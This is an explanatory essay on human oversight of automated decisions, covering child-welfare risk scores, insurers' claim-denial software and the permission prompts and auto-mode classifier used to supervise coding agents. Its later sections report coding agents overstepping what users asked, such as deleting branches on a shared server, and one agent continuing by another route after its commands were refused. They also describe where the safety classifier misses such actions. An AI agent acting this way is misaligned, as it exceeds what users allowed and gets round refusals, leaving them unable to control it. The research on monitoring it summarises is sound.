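A call screener questioned the caller, searched the records, ran the tool and recommended what to do, and a supervisor made the final decision. For most reports, the tool only supported that decision. But if a child's placement score reached 18, the tool displayed "mandatory screen-in". The county had made investigation the default for these reports, though the supervisor could still screen one out after documenting a reason.

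### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this glitch to test whether staff followed the wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the original scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to make the comparison useful.

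Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have treated all reports with the same displayed score alike. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to screen it in whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

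Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, which suggests that they weren't all ignoring it. Before, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have received the mandatory label. Afterward, they screened in 71% of such reports, while the share of all reports they screened in stayed at about 45%.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the mandatory label appeared in error, they still screened in 57% of reports, compared with 66% of all reports that showed the label. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but the label probably influenced decisions somewhat even when it was wrong.

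A recalculated score is a better prediction but still only a prediction, so staff decisions that match it aren't necessarily right. The investigators' findings provide further evidence, since investigators never see the score. Among the same reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where the tool had underestimated the risk, but in only 15% of the others.

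De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught errors because they could still hear the caller and open the original records, which showed the missing history. The staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, but that advantage may not last. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners in 2021 for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), and four of the screeners had never done the job without the tool.

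### Racial disparities, with and without discretion

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with a rule that used the tool alone and screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under that rule, compared with 9 points in the staff's decisions.

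The county then told them that their data contained errors. Using corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, got these results:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
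| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held with the corrected data, although the hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of more children of both races, so the comparison is a little uneven. In the original analysis, staff had the smaller gap whichever cut-off score the researchers tried. The tool alone had originally seemed 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. That seems wise, because the decision to investigate a family also affects whether the predicted outcome happens.

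The interviews suggest why staff produced a smaller gap. Several said they were not trying to, and one supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome". They were mostly correcting for what they saw as the tool's mistakes, and one of their main complaints was that it gave too much weight to contact with public services. A poor family that uses public mental health care leaves records in the county's data, while a richer family that pays a private therapist does not. Black families in the county have more of these records on average, so giving the records less weight narrows the gap. Five caseworkers also said they thought about race directly, because they believed people report Black families too readily.

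Other overrides had nothing to do with race. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report with a score of 20, the highest possible, about a child who was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because investigating the home would have served no purpose. Another caseworker recommended investigating a mother of four whose score was only 11. The caseworker said that none of the concerns (alleged drug use, a truancy report the month before, neglected teeth, young children) would have been enough alone, but together they were. Both caseworkers used professional judgement about details that the score leaves out.

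### The case against discretion

The same freedom lets staff bring in their own biases. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone, so decisions staff made with the tool should be compared with those they made before they had it. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to be screened in. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward.

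That is a bigger improvement than the table above suggests, perhaps because they counted reports instead of children and covered 2010 to 2019. Some of the gap remained both before and after, even when they adjusted for how likely a child was to enter foster care if left at home, so different levels of risk do not fully explain it.

The racial gap closed most for reports with the highest scores, where an investigation is usually the default. Some screeners had shown very large racial gaps before the tool was introduced, and the differences between the 29 screeners in the analysis narrowed afterwards. On this evidence, making it harder to disagree with the tool made decisions fairer, which counts against the view that discretion protected families.

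Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool for the county, and the study cannot rule out the effects of other changes made around the same time. The overall gap also widened again in later years, though it stayed smaller for high-risk reports.

The default may not be essential either. *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a field experiment that randomly showed a risk score to some child-protection workers elsewhere and not to others. The score came with no default and still reduced racial disparities among low-risk children. But only about 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the result may not hold in Pittsburgh.

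These findings can be reconciled. The racial gap in decisions by staff using the tool was smaller than the tool alone would have produced, and probably smaller than before the tool was introduced. The tool may have restrained the most biased screeners while staff corrected some of its bias against families with long records. But discretion can also increase disparities. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings by Alex Albright in which judges' departures from a risk tool widened the racial gap.

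### Pressure to agree

Staff in Allegheny also felt that they could not disagree with the score too often. An analytics team discussed override rates at monthly meetings, and one supervisor said, "Someone's watching". Nobody told staff what rate was acceptable, but in some months they sensed that they had exceeded it. Kawakami and colleagues found that some staff sometimes accepted a score against their own judgement.

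Agreeing was also less work, because a supervisor had to write an explanation to override the mandatory label. This requirement was meant to encourage reflection and help the county improve the tool, but staff found writing the explanations tedious. They didn't always get a reply, the replies often explained why the score had been right, and some staff gave up commenting. Staff also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

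A score is hard to dispute when nobody will explain it. The county deliberately told staff little about how the tool worked because it worried they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out themselves by placing informal bets on the next score or running the tool twice, with and without a particular relative. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information.

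Screeners also got almost no feedback on their own decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that they generally never learned what became of a child, except in rare cases of death or near-death. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found out what happened to the women they recalled, so they had a much better chance to learn when to overrule the AI.

Allegheny's screeners therefore kept their authority and a good deal of influence, but had little say over the arrangement. The county still uses the tool and has revised it several times. Categories of allegation now count towards the score, as staff had asked. For reports under what is now called the "high-risk protocol", staff see the label without a number, and a supervisor can still overrule it.

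### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. In 2023 the newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna met this requirement. Its PXDX system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would cover the procedure. If it was not, the claim went to one of Cigna's medical directors for denial.

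PXDX is closer to a lookup table than to modern AI, but it fits the definition of human-in-the-loop because no denial went out until a doctor signed it. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one said. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours.

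The system was designed for this speed. An ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper for Cigna than reviewing it. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PXDX, said that having doctors review each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

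One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had found a deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. The patient, a doctor, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

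Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment and so do not stop anyone from getting care. They can still leave a patient with the bill.

### naviHealth: within 1% of the prediction

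Unlike Cigna's doctors, naviHealth's staff knew a lot about their patients. The company, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020, managed nursing-home and rehabilitation stays for Medicare Advantage plans (private health plans for older Americans). Its software, nH Predict, compared each patient with six million others in a database to predict how long the patient would need to stay.

In a 2023 series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth relied on these predictions when it ended coverage. Two days before one patient's payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that the patient no longer qualified. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), summarising the series, adds that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

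Case managers had good reason not to dispute the predictions. Ars Technica, citing STAT's documents, reports that naviHealth told them in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series describes this as an overall target, so one patient's long stay could presumably offset another's short one. But case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, and one told STAT she had lost her job partly because she missed it.

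A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions were "estimates only", meant to help plan a patient's discharge, and that the company did not use them to decide coverage. Even if no written rule made the predictions decisive, a target of 1% would have much the same effect, because it leaves case managers almost no room to act on what they know about a patient.

### Why the same right meant different things

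| | Allegheny County | Cigna (PXDX) | naviHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | About 6 minutes for a supervisor, after a screener's work | 1.2 seconds on average | No comparable figure |
| Information beyond the software's output | The caller's account, county records, colleagues' views | None from the patient's file, according to former employees | Knowledge of the patient's condition |
| Cost of disagreeing | A written explanation and monitoring of override rates | Time, on a job that Cigna measured by volume | Discipline or dismissal for missing the target |
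| Who can correct an error | A supervisor, or an investigator if the report is screened in | The patient, by appealing | The patient, by appealing |

The Allegheny figure is rough. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of 90 minutes, and explaining their thinking aloud may have slowed the supervisors down. Even so, they spent about 300 times as long per decision as Cigna's doctors did.

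Professional judgement seems to require time and information, since nobody can find a reason to reject a denial in 1.2 seconds without the file. But these are not enough. At naviHealth, case managers could see that a patient wasn't ready to go home, and their employer penalised them for acting on that judgement. Allegheny also monitored its staff, but nobody there reported losing a job over an override, and supervisors continued to overrule the tool fairly often.

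### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The driver who gets control back from Autopilot a second before a crash is in much the same position.

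Cigna's medical directors fit this description in part. The denial letters carried their names and did not name the list that produced the denials. When ProPublica described PXDX to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator replied that medical directors would have difficulty complying with state law if they were only rubber-stamping the software's output. But these well-paid doctors could have asked to see the files, so they had more control than Elish's term implies.

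In court, blame has shifted from the reviewers to the companies. Patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the Cigna plaintiffs allege that the company failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California requires, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that employees had to follow nH Predict strictly and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both companies deny wrongdoing. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the breach-of-contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed and dismissed the others, and in March a judge in California let part of the Cigna case proceed. Neither ruling decided whether the denials were lawful. UnitedHealth has since dropped the naviHealth name. California has passed SB 1120, which requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary.

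A supervisor in Allegheny probably risks less blame by agreeing with the tool. Suppose a report scores 19 but the supervisor thinks the child is safe. If the supervisor screens it out and the child is later hurt, the county has a written explanation of the override with the supervisor's name on it. If the supervisor sends an investigator and the visit needlessly upsets a family, the file shows only that someone followed the protocol.

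## Programmers approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

Programmers who let an AI agent run commands on their own computers have a better reason to read before they approve than Cigna's doctors, who signed denials that would never affect them personally. A bad command can delete the programmers' work or break their company's website. Until recently, coding agents commonly asked for approval before each potentially risky action, which kept a person in the loop in the strictest sense. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic stopped requiring these approvals by default, on the grounds that many people had stopped reading the requests.

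### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent is an AI agent that does programming. To fix a failing test, for example, it reads the relevant files, edits some of them and runs commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Most of these commands, such as listing files or rerunning the test, are harmless. But a shell command can also erase a folder, publish private code or change a live database, and the damage may not show in the finished code.

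Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file edit and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The prompt shows the command, and the programmer can approve it, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse. The agent waits until the programmer responds.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, of a command that a programmer might reject when prompted. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete some of them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A programmer who reads the command can stop it if they notice that it affects the server.

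A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for safe commands. The result is approval fatigue, a decline in attention when people must approve many, mostly harmless, actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the paper's survey of 107 practitioners, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

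Many users had already found ways around the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The automated check would therefore replace these workarounds as well as careful human review.

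### The automated check

Anthropic introduced the check, called auto mode, as an option in March 2026. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans on 14 August, and Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps in late October. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

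In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. It first makes a quick decision about each action, then reasons at length only about those it flags. When it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return.

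The programmer has therefore moved from in the loop to on the loop.

### The tester study

To compare the two designs, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

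The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
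| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company had let a command run only when both the classifier and the person approved it, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The person would have had to answer every prompt for an improvement of about half a percentage point.

The improvement is small partly because testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 6 of those 116 commands, but would have stopped about 16 if they had caught 13.6% of them, as they did overall. Some dangerous commands are probably hard for both people and classifiers to recognise, and a second check adds little when it misses the same commands as the first.

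Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click through quickly also see more prompts, which could account for part of it.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. The prompt may also be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on a user's files. Its example, `python3 setup.py`, looks routine, but approving it lets the computer run whatever the script contains. Even an attentive programmer would have to open the script to know whether it was safe.

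### How far to trust the 13.6%

Several features of the study probably made human review look worse than it is in everyday work. The testers' own projects were not at risk, and they lacked the knowledge of the code that might have made a command look odd. Each saw only one planted command, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its article and "developers" in its chart, so it is unclear how closely they resemble the programmers who use Claude Code every day. Anthropic also commissioned the study and sells the product that did better in it.

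The detection rates also don't measure false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic had earlier found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, which is a tolerable rate.

People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. The people and tasks differed too much from Anthropic's to show which of these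 conditions mattered most, but the result shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

The independent programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He adds that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Both points seem right, whatever the exact figure for the testers.

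### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

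These figures are shares of the flagged sessions, and the two modes may have had different shares flagged, so they don't establish that auto mode cuts accidents by more than half. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, making auto mode slightly worse. With other flagging rates, auto mode could be even better than the published figures suggest.

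Users had also chosen their own mode. Some engineers return to manual approval when they work on live systems, as Anthropic recommends, and serious accidents are more likely there whether a person or the classifier approves the commands. Half of users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so part of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands they were never asked to approve. The figures are somewhat reassuring about auto mode, but only random assignment could show that the classifier caused the difference.

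### When the danger depends on what the user meant

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so recognising them required no knowledge of what the user wanted. Many real mistakes can be recognised only in context. For example, deleting a branch is fine if the user meant that branch, but a serious mistake if a colleague was still working on it.

The classifier is weaker on such cases. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of these misses, it correctly identified the action as risky but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The test is small, and Anthropic has since changed the model behind the classifier. Some of the 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them, so people do catch mistakes of this kind. Anthropic wrote in the same article that auto mode is "arguably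 a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

An independent test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a bigger problem. They gave agents routine maintenance jobs such as cancelling tasks and cleaning up old files. The requests often omitted an important limit, such as that the agent should delete only the user's own files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went too far and blocked 19 of the 52 legitimate ones. It had little chance of doing well because most of the limits were missing from the information it received.

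The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without an added sentence stating the limits. In this second run, the classifier approved 16 of the 24 excessive actions without the sentence and 2 with it. It also blocked far fewer legitimate actions when the sentence was included. When the agents repeated the whole jobs with the limits in writing, they proposed no excessive actions.

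The programmer's knowledge therefore still matters a lot, much as the clinical history did for radiologists reading X-rays alongside CheXpert. A permission prompt lets the programmer use that knowledge just before a command runs, if they are still reading the prompts. If the programmer writes down the limits at the start, the classifier can apply them to every command. But neither Anthropic's tester study nor Yang and colleagues' experiment had programmers review actions based on their own vague requests, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes the programmers would have caught.

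### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also draw up a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic presents the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. If so, programmers still exercise judgement, but mainly on what the agent should do and much less on each step it takes.

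A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most commands are harmless and users who read every one might correctly reject only 3%. But this probably doesn't fully explain the rate, since people in the tester study also approved most of the dangerous commands.

The two kinds of rejection also mean different things. In the plan dialog, users can reject a plan only by choosing "No, keep planning", and they then tell the agent what to change. Many plan rejections may therefore be ordinary requests for revision, part of co-planning, in which person and agent work out a plan together.

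A plan also contains many steps, so there is more in it to object to. Suppose a programmer objects to 3% of all steps and rejects any plan that contains at least one of them. If the objections are independent, the programmer approves a plan with *n* steps with probability 0.97ⁿ. For 16 steps that is 61%, so the programmer rejects 39% of plans. On these assumptions, someone who paid the same attention to plans and commands would produce both of Anthropic's figures.

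Finally, plans are easier to judge than individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, whereas most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line. More informative prompts might therefore get some of the attention that programmers now give to plans.

Survey evidence supports the idea that programmers care most about the direction of the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, though this may be because such commands are rarer.

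Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, nearly the same as the 67% among other developers. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, against 43% of those who hadn't), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents.

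Reviewing plans instead of individual commands doesn't guarantee that a programmer's judgement is independent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with an agent that leaned towards one of two defensible methods. A coin flip decided which method, and the analysts went along with the agent's preferred one 86% of the time. A programmer who sends back 39% of plans may still accept the agent's basic approach in nearly all of them.

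### What programmers lose and gain without prompts

The most obvious gain is uninterrupted time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which draws on interviews with three of Anthropic's customers, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, said, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." Anthropic selected these customers, so they are probably more enthusiastic than most, but the wish to stop clicking is clearly widespread.

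The programmer formally gives up a veto over each command. If programmers resemble the testers, most had little influence through that veto and lose little without it. Those who did read every command lose more, as do those whose work depends on unwritten limits. They can restore the prompts with a keystroke, and the customers Vorwerck interviewed do something similar for selected tasks. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare company, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

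Prompts also kept programmers informed, even when they only glanced at them. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found individual requests easy to understand but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing them. In the survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 56% wanted finer control over what it could access. A log lets programmers find out what happened without watching, though it doesn't stop a bad command.

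Refusing a command also didn't necessarily stop what the agent was trying to do. Another interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue in a different way and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Auto mode has the same weakness, because the agent is supposed to look for an alternative after a block. A rule that forbids a kind of action is firmer, because Claude Code enforces such rules in every mode.

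However, not everyone will set firm rules in advance just because a tool allows it. Yan let one group of participants decide beforehand whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked them about. They blocked fewer such actions than the people who had reviewed every action one at a time. Programmers may be better at setting limits than these participants were.

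Participants in Yan's experiment reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one in which they blocked the fewest excessive actions, so how much control they felt was a poor indicator of how much influence they had.

Anthropic chose the new default, but users had some say in the change. Individuals can switch back, and people who had already picked another mode kept it unless they agreed to change. Employers can set a default for everyone or turn auto mode off. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Many users had also shown that they didn't want prompts by disabling them, though Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a settled preference. Anthropic's case for the change rests largely on evidence that people weren't checking, which makes it stronger than a case that treats approvals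 as proof that the actions are safe.

Programmers have handed over more control than responsibility to coding agents. Kunsman said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A prompt at least showed programmers the command before they took responsibility for it, but it also left a record of their approval that others could use to blame them. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it work until 5 a.m., when it had three proposed code changes ready. Nobody was on the loop while he slept, so he had to wait until morning to review its work.

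## Programmers supervising agents and reviewing the results

Programmers now commonly review an agent's finished work, as Zhou did in the morning. By early 2026, agents were common in software development and rare almost everywhere else, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

While an agent works, the programmer is on the loop. When it finishes, the programmer is usually back in the loop for one decision, whether to accept the code. This design depends on programmers being able to judge code they did not write and mostly did not watch the agent write.

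### A working day

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The programmers described four kinds of oversight, which roughly follow the order of a day's work.

The first comes before the agent starts work. Some programmers maintain a file of standing instructions about the project, which one programmer called "the most important asset". Some list things the agent must never delete. Others keep the default settings. One had no choice, because another team had set up the agent and probably picked the AI model too.

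The programmer and agent then co-plan: the programmer asks for a plan, questions it ("why do you think we need two classes?") and has the agent revise it. If the agent keeps misinterpreting the request, the programmer may write the crucial piece of code by hand. Programmers also split large jobs into small parts that they can test separately. One learned to stay somewhat involved after an agent made an important technical decision and, hours later, made a different one elsewhere in the same project without accounting for the first.

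Once an agent started work, few of the 17 programmers read its reasoning or log. Programmers instead noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking far too long. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, so one programmer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Programmers who don't watch an agent work can use the time to run another agent or do something else. One programmer gives two agents the same request and trusts the answer more if they agree. In a separate set of interviews, one participant admitted to scrolling through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background.

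The programmers talked most about the last stage, reviewing the finished code. One reads and approves "every single line", because colleagues make decisions that rely on knowing exactly how the code works. Another is happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing an agent's code is harder than reviewing one's own, and one programmer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. If the programmer asks the agent to fix a fault, the review starts again, because the agent may have changed other things too.

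Faced with so much code, the programmers relied on four shortcuts:

- If the agent's plan was sound, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they treated it as correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- When they knew little about the subject, they trusted the agent. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit".

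Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. They may have been adequate for the small tasks these programmers gave their agents in 2025, but they are riskier for an agent that works for seven hours overnight, as Zhou's did.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar job long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for the person who remains:

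1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The person gets whatever is left over, which tends to include the hardest cases.
2. Skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only been monitoring for a long time may perform like the novice.
3. A person who isn't controlling a process lacks a detailed picture of its current state. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.
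4. The person usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands the most skill.
5. People are bad at watching for rare faults. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying effective attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
6. The employer installed the machine because it makes these decisions better than a person. The person therefore cannot check each decision as the machine makes it, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

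Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". An alarm could detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suspected that the most successful automated systems need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get so little practice.

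She also worried about what monitoring does to the worker, calling the job "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, managers had to be there during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators evidently wanted to do the work themselves.

Only some of this applies to programming. Programmers can take their time reviewing code because, unlike a chemical process, it doesn't change while they think. They can also undo many mistakes and write tests that check a result without redoing the work. The half-hour limit on attention therefore matters less to them than it did to plant operators. But they still lose practice at writing code, and they often begin a review without the detailed knowledge they would have gained by writing the code themselves.

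### Performance before and after a breakdown

Bainbridge drew on a few studies and many examples. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A low-degree system might only gather information, while a high-degree one would also choose an action and carry it out.

They ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

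| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person took over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine performance and made people worse at taking over. It also seemed to reduce their workload, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

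Both effects on performance were stronger in six experiments in which the more automated system went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure seems to come from only two of the six. CheXpert only analysed information, giving radiologists a probability, whereas a coding agent chooses actions and carries them out.

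Tau shows only the direction of an effect, not how much performance people lost in these experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what people will do in complex workplaces at all, because nobody can work out how complex systems will behave from simpler ones. The failures also differ, since in these experiments the automation broke down and the person had to take over, whereas a coding agent often hands over plausible code with a mistake in it.

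### Active, confident and wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people handle that kind of mistake. They gave 36 people who knew some Python, a programming language, two rounds of three short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In each round, one of the agent's programs was correct, one had an error that made the automated checks fail, and one had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and let them read, test and edit the code or question the agent for as long as they liked.

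The researchers distinguish three things that "oversight" can mean:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code or running tests.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they find the defect and fix it.

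Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. They had also done some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, so most were not simply accepting the code. The table shows how far they got:

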